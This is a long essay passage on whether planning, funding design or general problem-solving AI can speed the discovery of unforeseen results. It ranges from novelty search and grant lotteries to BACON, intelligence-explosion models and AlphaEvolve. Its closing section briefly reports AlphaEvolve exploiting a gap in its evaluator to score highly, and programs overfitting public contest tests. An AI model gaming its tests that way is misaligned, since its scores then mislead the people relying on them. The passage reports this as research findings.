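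They trace the difference to the order of the steps. The images the skull evolved from had become symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, so the skull inherited the symmetry. Gradient descent optimised for the finished picture from the start. If this is right, a fixed goal can have a hidden drawback even when the search succeeds, because the result is harder to build on, just as a student who memorises the answers to an exam can get full marks and still be unable to do next year's course.

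The evidence comes from three pictures, and Kumar and colleagues present the wider claim as a hypothesis. They do not argue that breeding is generally a better method, and they accept that other uses of gradient descent might give tidier networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) later obtained partly organised networks while training towards a fixed picture, but only with particular wiring and a suitable number of layers. A fixed target therefore makes a disorderly result likely but not inevitable.

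### Ambitious and modest goals

Stanley and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) extended the argument to science, technology and much of life. *Review Essay* recounts that early radio engineers used vacuum tubes to detect signals, and that decades later ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, needed over 18,000 of them. Someone who wanted to build a computer in 1900 would have had no obvious reason to work on radio. In workshop slides, Stanley called the pattern universal and wrote that stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product".

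Stanley and Lehman make an exception for modest goals, which they say people reach by planning all the time. *Review Essay* puts the Moon landing close to this group, because by the 1960s engineers could break much of it down into smaller problems. Nobody could have broken it down that way in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon.

If a trip to the Moon can count as a modest goal, the exception for modest goals is broad. It also makes the main claim less informative, because if an ambitious goal is one whose steps nobody can see, it is nearly true by definition that nobody can plan how to reach it. A funder needs to know which kind of goal it has, and this can be hard to tell in advance. Le Verrier could not have known that finding Neptune was a modest goal and explaining Mercury's orbit an ambitious one.

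The vacuum tube also fits the pattern of penicillin and CRISPR. Nobody developed it to build computers, but ENIAC's designers knew what they wanted to build and chose tubes for it. Stanley and Lehman's examples are strong evidence that planners often cannot specify the early steps, but much weaker evidence that planning is useless for the last ones.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Engineers can also combine a goal with a search for variety. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a method called MAP-Elites. Suppose an engineer wants a fast robot. She divides all possible designs into cells by height and weight, and the program keeps the fastest robot found so far in each cell. It repeatedly picks one of these robots at random, makes an altered copy and measures the copy's height, weight and speed. The program keeps the copy if its cell is empty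 or holds a slower robot.

A tall, slow robot can therefore survive without competing against short, fast ones, and its descendants may be faster than any of them. Unlike in novelty search, a design can't take an occupied cell just by being different.

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with a program that looked only for the single best network, running each method 20 times on networks that had to recognise patterns. MAP-Elites found better networks. The ancestors of good networks had often passed through distant parts of the map. They called these results preliminary and said they would repeat the experiments. Earle and colleagues report from earlier work that this kind of diversity also helps when the target is a known Picbreeder image.

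A funder could apply the same idea by ranking proposals within many small fields and funding the best in each, instead of ranking them all together. Somebody would still have to choose the fields, just as Mouret and Clune's engineer has to choose height and weight, and a proposal that fit none of the fields could not compete.

### Scientists on a landscape

Scientists can learn from each other's results, which changes how a group searches. In a 2009 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon represented a research topic as a landscape on a grid. Each square stands for an approach, a combination of a question, instruments, methods and background theory, and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills, and the simulated scientists can see only the squares next to their own.

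Some of these scientists are followers, who look for approaches that others have already tried and found better than their own. Others are mavericks, who prefer untried approaches. Mavericks found the hills more reliably and explored more of them. Adding a few mavericks to a group of followers also helped the followers, who could learn from what the mavericks found. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that science benefits from a division of labour between the two.

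In 2015, Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson identified errors behind this conclusion. They argued that seeking untried approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any benefit from mixing strategies. On more complicated landscapes, they found reasons to doubt that scientists gain by learning from each other. Johanna Thoma pointed out that year that in the original model it would be best if everyone were a maverick. In her own version, where scientists could move further in one step and knew more about distant work, a division of labour was useful.

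The results therefore depend heavily on the shape of the landscape and on what the scientists can see, and nobody knows the shape of a real landscape. The models are better at showing which assumptions matter than how many mavericks a field needs. Like the example of the DNA bases, they also leave out unknown unknowns, because every approach is on the grid from the start.

### Peer review against a lottery

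Shahar Avin added a funding agency to this kind of model in *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019). His simulated scientists need a grant to work on an approach, and the agency can award grants by several methods, including peer review and lottery. Reviewers can judge only approaches close to those already studied. A discovery also changes the landscape by making nearby approaches less novel, and so less valuable, and sometimes by creating new hills elsewhere. Avin found that peer review did well on small landscapes, but methods with some random choice did significantly better on large ones.

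In a simpler example with invented numbers, an agency receives 100 proposals a year and can fund 20. Ninety are in an established field. The other ten are in unexplored territory, where reviewers see no reason to fund them, but each has a 5% chance of finding a large new field if funded. Reviewers who rank all 100 will never fund any of the ten. A lottery gives each proposal a 20% chance of a grant, so the chance of finding a large new field is about 10% a year and 63% over ten years.

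The agency gives up its reviewers' skill in exchange. The size of that loss depends on how much more the reviewers' picks return than projects chosen at random. In this example, a randomly chosen project in the established field returns 1 on average, and a project in unexplored territory returns nothing unless it finds the new field.

| Average return on a reviewed project | Cost of using a lottery for ten years | What the new field must be worth to justify it |
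| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 420 | About 660, or 11 years of the agency's reviewed output |
| 1.2 | 60 | About 95, or 4 years of the agency's reviewed output |

So the case for a lottery is strongest where much remains unexplored and reviewers do little better than chance, as they seem to when judging the strongest NIH proposals. An agency can also fund ten projects by review and draw the other ten by lottery from the remaining proposals. This gives it a 43% chance of finding the new field within ten years, while giving up about half as much as a full lottery would.

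### Longer grants and fewer tests

The robots in the hard maze failed because the program kept only those that already looked closer to the exit. A scientist who has to show progress every few years to renew a grant may face a similar problem. In a 2011 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso looked for such an effect among 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, appointed in the mid-1990s. HHMI funds people instead of specified projects, usually for five-year terms. It encourages them to change direction, and its first review is lenient. NIH grants are typically shorter and fund a project that the applicant has described in advance.

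Azoulay and colleagues compared the 73 HHMI scientists with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and relied mostly on NIH funding. After allowing for differences in the scientists' earlier records, they estimated that HHMI funding increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the 1% most cited by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than their least cited paper from before their appointment.

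Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign that these scientists were taking more risks. But in their figures, the number of flops grew about as fast as the total number of papers, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share that became great successes rose by about 40%. Greater risk-taking would be expected to raise both shares, so this looks more like better research.

The comparison was not an experiment, so it can't show how much of the difference came from freedom and patience. HHMI chose its scientists carefully, and its committees may have recognised promise that did not yet appear in the scientists' records. HHMI also gives more money than a typical NIH grant does.

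In a laboratory experiment published in 2013, Florian Ederer and Manso isolated the effect of patience. Volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could make small improvements to a standard plan or look for a much better one, which usually meant earning less at first. Those paid based on their profits in the last ten rounds were more likely to find the best location for the stand than those paid based on their profits in all 20. Both groups had the same fixed goal, profit, so the difference came from whether early failures reduced their pay.

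### What grant lotteries have found so far

Several funders now award some grants partly at random. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done so since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Reviewers decide only whether each proposal is workable and could be transformative, and the council draws the winners from those that pass. In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany began a trial in which a jury chose some projects and the foundation drew the rest by lot from the other good proposals. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only between proposals whose scores are too close to separate.

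Applicants seem to accept lotteries within limits. In a 2020 survey of Explorer Grant applicants, 63% thought a lottery was an acceptable way to award those grants and 25% did not. Only 40% supported lotteries for other types of grant. In 2022, the British Academy began choosing the winners of its small grants by lottery from all proposals of sufficient quality, and it has since reported more diversity among applicants and winners.

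Finn Luebber and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025 on a German programme that held the lottery first and asked only the winners for full proposals, which reviewers then judged. The change coincided with a higher proportion of women and a lower estimated cost, since far fewer people wrote unsuccessful proposals. But the programme funded university teaching projects, and because the study compared different funding rounds, other changes between them may have contributed.

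These results concern fairness, cost and who applies, which funders can measure quickly. It is much harder to find out whether lotteries lead to better discoveries. Suppose 5% of reviewed projects and 7% of randomly chosen ones eventually produced a major result. That would be a large improvement, but a trial would need about 2,200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Funders would have to pool their results, because a programme that made 20 awards a year by lottery would take 110 years to reach that number.

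## Would a general problem-solving machine speed up discovery?

Funders can choose how patient to be and how much to leave to a lottery, but somebody still has to think of the experiments. Step 4 of the argument is that a machine that could do this would be useful, but would speed up discovery less than one would expect from its intelligence. Researchers began trying to build general problem solvers in the 1950s, and one of them, Herbert Simon, came to believe that scientific discovery is a kind of problem solving.

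### The General Problem Solver and BACON

In 1957 Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference, and looked up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Someone late for work reasons the same way. The difference is the distance to work, and a car reduces distance, but its battery is flat, so the new goal is to charge it.

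The program could prove theorems in logic and solve several kinds of puzzle. But for each problem, people first had to write down the possible situations, the actions, and which differences each action reduces. The method also works badly when reaching the goal requires steps that seem to lead away from it. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are missionaries. Partway through, two people have to row back to the bank they started from.

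Simon later argued that scientists discover things by the same kind of search. Popper had denied that there is any logical method for having new ideas. Simon replied in a 1973 essay that a method of discovery only has to find patterns more efficiently than trying possibilities at random, and does not have to guarantee success.

In the late 1970s Pat Langley, who worked with Simon, began writing a series of programs called BACON that looked for laws in tables of numbers. They relied on a few rules of thumb:

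- If a quantity stays constant, propose a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.

The table shows how these rules lead to a law about the planets. *D* is a planet's distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's, and *P* is the number of years it takes to orbit the Sun.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
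| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program calculates *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet. This is the third law of planetary motion, which Johannes Kepler published in 1619 after many years of work.

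BACON could also introduce quantities that were not in its data, so such a program can produce at least some concepts. When it found Ohm's law, its data included measurements of the current through various wires and batteries, but only names for the wires and batteries. BACON gave each wire a number that amounted to its conductance, and each battery a number that amounted to its voltage.

However, people had already done much of the work. They chose the columns, left out irrelevant facts such as the planets' colours, and knew that there was a law to find. Yulin Qin and Simon gave Kepler's numbers to 14 people without saying what the numbers were, and four found the law. If the law is that easy to find from two columns of figures, Kepler's achievement must have been largely in working out the distances and thinking to compare these columns. BACON is good evidence that a machine can solve a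 problem somebody has stated, which step 4 accepts, but weak evidence that a machine can find the problem.

### Is a general problem solver possible?

Some people think no machine could be good at solving problems in general. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These show that all search methods that never repeat a trial do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

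Suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens the first box and finds nothing. Of the four remaining arrangements, two have a prize in the second box and two have one in the third. However clever she is, she has no reason to prefer either box.

The theorem is correct, but it averages over every possible arrangement, and when there are many boxes, nearly all arrangements have no pattern. Real problems usually have one. For example, similar molecules often behave similarly, so a chemist who has found one that works has reason to try others like it. If prizes tended to be in neighbouring boxes, the searcher who found the first box empty should open the third one next.

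The theorem still matters for unknown unknowns, because a searcher who relies on a pattern does worse than chance where the opposite pattern holds. A machine that learned from past discoveries will search a new area well only if that area resembles the ones it learned from.

Doubters also appeal to a looser principle, that improving one ability means giving up some of another. Evolution has never produced an animal that hunts better than a pack of orcas, lives in boiling water and breeds as fast as bacteria. The technology writer Kevin Kelly applies this principle to minds in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He thinks that intelligence has many dimensions (a squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns) and that no general-purpose machine can match specialized machines at their own tasks.

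But such trade-offs are unavoidable only for a design that is already as good as possible. Humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and nobody has shown that humans are near the limit. A general machine could also write a specialised program whenever it needed one, as people do. To speed up science, it would have to outperform human researchers, but not every specialised tool.

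### Distance and reach

In 1965, I. J. Good, who published the method for estimating the chance of something new, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

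Kruel's image of a searchlight is an objection to this conclusion, and it is easy to turn into a small model. Let the time to the next discovery be its distance divided by the searcher's reach, meaning the distance the searcher can cover in a year. If each discovery increases the distance by a fraction *a* and the reach by a fraction *b*, then after *n* discoveries the next one takes

Tₙ = T₀ × ((1 + a) / (1 + b))ⁿ

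where *T₀* is the time the first one took. The table assumes that this was one year.

| | Distance grows 20%, reach 10% | Distance grows 10%, reach 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the next discovery after 10 | 2.4 years | 0.42 years |
| Time for the next discovery after 50 | 78 years | 5 days |
| Discoveries in the first 100 years | 26 | No limit |

In the right-hand column, all the discoveries together take only 12 years, however many there are. Experiments and computers have limits, so such favourable figures could not last for ever. But if they held for even a few dozen steps, Good would be right about the explosion. Kruel doubts that they would, but he has no measurements of either figure.

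A machine could speed up science even without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the unfavourable figures apply to everybody, but the machine starts with ten times the reach of human researchers. It then takes a tenth of the time over each step, so in ten years it makes the 26 discoveries that would take people a hundred. But its progress slows, and after a hundred years it has made 51 discoveries, about twice as many as people would have. So even if Kruel is right about distance and reach, his argument counts much more against a runaway process than against a large speed-up at the start.

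### The replies to Kruel

A defender of step 4 could object that the model assumes what it should prove, because it gives intelligence some reach towards results nobody has conceived of. Readers who replied to *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* offered reasons to think intelligence has some such reach. One pointed out that innovations are more common where scientists are more numerous, cleverer and better connected, and have more time to think. If novelty were only luck, it would be odd for cleverness to matter. Another reader answered that the returns diminish, since some universities now have more scientists than there were at any point in the nineteenth century, but nobody keeps producing ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations. Both observations fit the model, with reach and distance growing together.

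Other readers questioned whether an unknown unknown is needed. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, they argued, so further improvements could come from running the same process faster, or from running an existing mind at a higher speed. One reader thought that calling discovery "dumb luck" leaves out what intelligence contributes. For example, an intelligent problem-solver would look for a quick way to find the ten-billionth digit of pi, even though patiently working through the sum would also produce it.

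Kruel's comparison of aircraft with birds and insects was also weak. Small things are stronger for their weight than large ones whatever their design, so a small animal can outdo an aircraft in some ways without being better designed. Another reader added that cars and trains carry people much faster than animals can travel, and for longer. Kruel had also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017, but chess has fixed rules and the result is clear as soon as a game ends, so AlphaZero succeeded at the kind of problem step 4 allows.

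The reader who gave the most technical reply supported Kruel. Designing circuits and managing a computer's memory both involve problems for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. If a machine tried to improve itself, each improvement might therefore soon be much harder than the last. The reader admitted that this is far from certain, because the cases that come up in practice may be much easier than the worst ones.

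### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In a 2020 paper, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tried to measure something like the growth of distance. They divided the rate of progress in several fields by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had then. In the model's terms, the distance to the next doubling had grown more than 18-fold, and the industry had extended its reach to match by hiring more researchers.

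"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimated that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years. At that rate, a machine that multiplied research effort by ten would offset 43 years of decline. It would offset fewer if productivity is falling because the easier ideas are running out, since faster research would use them up sooner. But a company can copy a machine far more quickly than a country can train scientists, so research effort could keep growing.

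One dispute about these figures is over how to measure progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in the early 1970s and means adding billions now. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen enormously. Bloom and his co-authors count percentages because economic growth is a percentage, but an idea need not improve things by a constant percentage.

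Another dispute is about whether ideas are to blame for slower growth. In 2025 Teresa Fort and four co-authors published a study of US firms over 46 years. They found that researchers were producing more patents each and that the link between patents and growth had been fairly stable, but that growth unrelated to patents had declined. This suggests a problem elsewhere in the economy, although firms can also file more patents without having more ideas.

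Another possible reason for the decline is that today's problems are harder to predict. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, suggest that many of the most important ones are now in biology, which lacks the kind of predictive theory that physics gave earlier inventors. AI might supply some of the missing predictions, which would make the decline partly reversible.

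None of this measures how hard it is to find results that nobody has yet conceived of. Bloom and his co-authors' best-known figure is about design, because engineers set the goal of doubling the transistors on a chip in advance. Improving chips could become steadily harder while unexpected discoveries in other fields stayed as frequent as before.

### Thinking faster

Suppose researchers make *n* trials a year, each with a chance *p* of turning up something valuable that nobody had conceived of. On average they will make *n* × *p* such discoveries a year. A machine could raise *n* by thinking faster or making trials cheaper, and raise *p* by choosing better or more varied trials. Most of step 4 is about *p*. But if *n* rises tenfold and *p* stays the same, there are ten times as many discoveries, so a defender also needs a reason why *n* cannot rise very much.

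Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief, which he rejects, that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that experiments on cells can take days, months or years, and that no amount of thought will speed up the cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, but not to make it instant.

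The limit is easy to calculate. Suppose that thinking takes 60% of the time in a research project and experiments take 40%. If thinking becomes *s* times as fast and experiments *e* times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by

1 / (0.6/s + 0.4/e)

If the experiments stay as they are, even instant thought makes the project only 2.5 times as fast.

| | Experiments as now | Experiments 4 times as fast | Experiments 10 times as fast |
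| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking as now | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Thinking 10 times as fast | 2.2 | 6.3 | 10 |
| Thinking 1,000 times as fast | 2.5 | 9.9 | 25 |

*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates the same limit with a shopping trip. If the trip takes three hours and two of them are on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts it to an hour and twelve minutes. But it argues that research is less restricted than this, because a very fast mind would look for ways to spend less time on experiments. It could:

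- find the answer in old data and skip the test
- think of a quicker test that is just as reliable
- run many rough tests at once instead of one careful one
- combine several experiments and untangle the results afterwards
- build equipment that works faster, such as a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug it wants to try
- list its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever is right

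These are sensible ideas that could speed up research considerably. In the table, if thought is instant, making experiments four times as fast raises the overall gain from 2.5 times to 10 times. But most of the methods require the researcher to know the question already. For example, a device that works for all ten guesses doesn't help if the truth is an eleventh that nobody has imagined.

Searching old data is a more promising way to find unknown unknowns. Mojica, for example, linked CRISPR to viruses by searching existing databases of DNA sequences. A machine that read everything could have made the link as soon as the databases contained the matching viral sequences.

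The page's example is general relativity. Astronomers tested it during an eclipse in 1919, but it already explained the orbit of Mercury, so a good reasoner could have accepted it without waiting. That seems right, and better thinking might even have produced the theory earlier, since Le Verrier knew about the excess shift in Mercury's orbit in 1859. But he relied on generations of astronomers' records of Mercury's position, which a genius in 1700 would not have had.

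The page also cites the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years instead of the planned 15 and came in $300 million under its $3 billion budget, after mapping most of the genome in its last two years with better methods. The overall time saved was modest, but if more than half the work took place in those two years, the project was then moving at least 5.5 times as fast as its average pace over the previous eleven. People had found a way round much of the bottleneck, though they were working towards a goal they had specified at the start.

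### Making trials cheaper

How people search depends on how much time and money a trial takes. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* contrasts software with space probes. Programmers can test a change in minutes, so they try things constantly and fix what breaks. A space probe costs too much for that, so engineers plan it for years. To prepare for unknown unknowns, they also fit it with general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth, in case somebody thinks of a new experiment after the launch.

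Computer simulation can make some trials almost free. But The Technium argues that a simulation runs faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out. This is a particular problem for exploratory research, since what it leaves out may be something nobody knew was important. A 1966 simulation of Yellowstone's hot springs, based on the accepted limits on life at the time, would have wrongly shown no life in the hottest water.

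Simulations can still surprise the people who write them. The rules of chess don't describe any strategy, but AlphaZero found strong ones by playing itself millions of times. Where scientists know the basic laws well, as in much of chemistry, a simulation may reveal consequences that nobody had worked out. Scientists still have to collect physical samples, such as bacteria, when they don't know the laws well enough to simulate what they're studying.

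### Choosing trials better

Agrawal and colleagues modelled what happens when a machine is better at predicting which trials will succeed. They adapted Weitzman's problem of Pandora and her boxes. A researcher has a list of possible designs, such as molecules that might work as a drug. A predictive model gives each one a probability of success, *q*, and she tests them from the most to the least promising. She stops when one works or when the next is no longer worth the cost of a test. The chance that she finds something in *n* tests is

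1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Suppose there are ten molecules and her theory gives each a 10% chance. If she is willing to test them all, she has a 65% chance of success and will need 6.5 tests on average. An AI then gives the five most promising molecules chances of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%, and correctly rules out the other five. She now has a 69% chance of success and needs 2.8 tests on average. The molecules are no better than before, and their chances still add up to 100%.

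These savings depend on how long a test takes. If each takes a day, she can test the five in order and stop at the first success. If each takes a year, she may prefer to test all five at once to get the answer sooner, even though she would be paying for tests she might not have needed. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of better predictions could be lost without investment in testing. They mention "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out and the AI learns from the result. In 2023 the Canadian government awarded one of its largest ever research grants to such a project.

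The model is a limited answer to step 4 because its list of designs is fixed. Agrawal and colleagues say that most current uses of AI in discovery also work from a fixed list, and that combining ideas more freely might require something closer to human intelligence. But searching a fixed list can lead to discoveries outside it. If a molecule works and nobody understands why, scientists may look for the reason and find a new mechanism.

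Research taste, the skill of choosing questions and experiments, is harder to learn than how to rank molecules. People have to learn which experiments on a new material will be informative, and an expert in one field usually needs time to develop that sense in another. A machine would have to learn it too, either from records of past research or by doing research. It could pool the experience of thousands of copies, which is more than any person could gain in a career. But it would learn fastest from results whose value soon becomes clear. In 1970, for example, a record of successful research would not have taught it to look for heat-stable enzymes.

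*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) uses a different model to show that a machine's skill can also change what human scientists choose to study. Gans represents questions as points on a line, with similar questions close together. Scientists answer some of them, and other people use the answers to make decisions about nearby questions. Gans assumes that an AI can perfectly answer the questions between two answered ones if those two are close enough, but cannot answer questions beyond them. For example, if a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg are known, the AI can predict its effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg.

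A scientist who goes a distance *d* beyond existing knowledge produces a benefit of *d* if the AI can fill the gap. If the AI cannot, the benefit is

d − d²/(6q)

where *q* now measures how much uncertainty decision-makers will tolerate. The subtracted part is there because a longer gap leaves people less sure about the questions inside it. If research costs almost nothing, a scientist without AI does best at a distance of 3*q*, where the benefit is 1.5*q*.

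| Largest gap the AI can fill | Distance the scientist chooses | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q | 3q, ignoring the AI | 1.5q |
| 2q | 2q | 2q |
| 4q | 4q | 4q |

In Gans's model, a moderately good AI makes research less adventurous, because scientists stay close enough to existing knowledge for the AI to be useful, while a very good one makes it more adventurous. Gans does not regard the cautious stage as a loss, since the benefit still rises from 1.5*q* to 2*q*. But his model can't be used to tell whether an AI could itself discover something no one has conceived of, because he assumes that it only fills gaps.

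### Making trials more varied

Running more copies of a machine adds little if they all produce the same ideas. Suppose 100 researchers each have a 1% chance of coming up with a missing idea. The chance that at least one of them will is 63% if they think independently, but only 1% if they are identical copies that always have the same ideas. Engineers can make copies differ by giving them different information or adding randomness, but randomness alone may not produce useful variety. When AI models replaced Picbreeder's users, they produced less striking pictures than people had, even when the models made some choices at random.

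Kelly, one of the people most sceptical of superhuman AI, is more hopeful about variety in machines than about their speed. He expects machines to think differently from people and to ask questions that no human would. On that view, one unusual machine could do more for discovery than a thousand fast imitations of a good scientist, which is an argument against step 4.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who devised novelty search, think that current methods of building AI neglect variety. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The mathematics assumes that people will use the program in the same world it trained in. Engineers collect problems, add others they can foresee, train one program on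 all of them and hope it will cope with anything else. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues argue that this approach leaves out unknown unknowns, which they more or less equate with "Knightian uncertainty".

Evolution keeps producing different organisms, and those that cannot survive an unforeseen change die out. Zebra mussels reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s and thrived there, although they had not evolved there. Few engineers would expect a self-driving car trained only in the United States to manage as well in Britain. Lehman and colleagues think science and markets also work largely by producing variety and filtering it.

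The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people notice the species that invade successfully and not the many that die in the ballast tank. The paper is also about whether a machine can cope with surprises, not whether it can make discoveries. Lehman and colleagues say they are not sceptical about machine intelligence, and they see nothing to stop engineers from building variety and filtering into AI.

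Researchers are already trying to repair the mathematics. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes a program that, when it meets a situation missing from its list, adds it and gives it a neutral starting value. In theory, the program then learns nearly as efficiently as one that faced no such surprises. Like the captain who revises his odds after hearing of a new continent, it can respond to an unknown unknown once it has met one, but the method doesn't help it find one sooner.

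*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) proposes combining both kinds of search. Optimisation would handle problems that people can already define, while an open-ended search for novelty would supply new solutions and even new goals to optimise for. Step 4 seems to assume that a problem-solving machine can only optimise. If the machine can also search for novelty, it no longer has a disadvantage compared with evolution, and it can still plan.

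A general problem-solving machine would still have to recognise which of its discoveries were worth keeping. *Thermus aquaticus* was in a public collection for well over a decade before anyone used it for PCR, and a machine that had discovered it in 1966 would have needed some reason to go back to it.

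## How do AI systems find new results, and can they tell which research will pay?

An AI system can identify its own successes if someone gives it a test. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, relies on such a test. The user writes a program that scores attempted solutions, a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) writes the attempts, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best and has the model vary them again. This process is close to Campbell's variation and selective retention, so studying it may show how blind a successful search is.

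### How AlphaEvolve works

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the method with a puzzle. Draw 50 points and join as many pairs of them as possible, without ever making a triangle or a loop of four lines. A standard search program starts with a random network, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps each change that improves the score. AlphaEvolve changes the program that draws the network instead:

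1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that returns a score. Here the score would be the number of lines, minus a penalty for each triangle or loop of four.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best programs so far and sends them to a language model, along with any advice from the user.
3. The model writes altered versions of them.
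4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the network it draws.
5. The programs with the highest scores join the collection, and the process returns to step 2.

The best possible network for this puzzle joins every point to seven others, which makes 175 lines. It is so regular that a short program can describe it. A search that changes one line at a time may never find it, because it can stop at an irregular network that no single change improves.

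For harder problems, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for an answer instead of producing one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow request to the language model can start a fast search through millions of candidates.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer to most of the 67 problems it was tried on and improved on it in several cases. For one of the simpler problems, beating the published record with the cheapest model cost only a few dollars in language model fees.

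### Are its trials blind?

The model's changes are only partly blind. If they were completely blind, a better model would be no more likely to suggest changes that work, but when Georgiev and colleagues compared two models on the same problem, the cheap one needed about twice as many requests as the expensive one. They say the gap tends to be larger on harder problems.

Some of the guidance for an AI system's search comes from the user. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find the smallest possible set of points with a certain property. It did poorly until the mathematicians told it the size of the smallest set they knew to be possible, without saying how to build one. It then improved immediately and eventually matched that size. Someone looking for an unknown unknown can't get this kind of hint, because nobody can tell her that the thing exists.

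Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded the trials in 121 runs of four similar systems, each run lasting 100 rounds of changes. They found much less foresight than one would infer from the final scores. The winning program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting program, so most of the work went into branches that did not produce it. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines already deleted from the same branch.

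The models mostly adjusted numbers in existing programs, although changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted their numbers with a standard tuning method, using only 24 tests per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they could compare, the tuned program did at least as well as the run's final result. Much of what looked like the evolution of new ideas was therefore numerical tuning.

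A theorem in Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpEvolve*, shows how much a search gains by learning from its trials. Suppose there are *K* possible programs. If the score of one says nothing about the score of another, the number of tests needed to find a good program grows in proportion to *K*. If the scores depend in a simple way on *d* features that the programs share, it grows only in proportion to

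d × log K

With a million programs and ten features, this is about 140, compared with a million. (Both figures leave out the same kind of multiplier, which depends on how noisy the scores are and how close to the best the program must be.)

But the searcher has to know which features matter. Chen and colleagues also prove that if two features always occur together in the programs a system tries, one can't tell from the scores which feature is responsible. A search that concentrates on its current best candidates runs into this problem. Their system therefore reserves some trials for random exploration, and needed up to five times fewer tests than its rivals. Georgiev and colleagues similarly found, by accident, that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model's ideas were worse but more varied.

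### What a score leaves out

AlphaEvolve works best when the evaluator rewards partial success. One of the 67 problems was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A score that counts touching pairs gives no credit for pairs that almost touch, so Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which made the search faster.

The evaluator also has to be exact. AlphaEvolve sometimes scored highly by exploiting a gap in the test, such as a condition the evaluator checked only at certain points. Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar problem with tasks from programming contests, where a program can do well on the public tests but badly on the hidden ones that decide the contest. On one task, two systems both improved on the public tests, but on the hidden tests one gained about 1,600 rating points and the other lost about as many.

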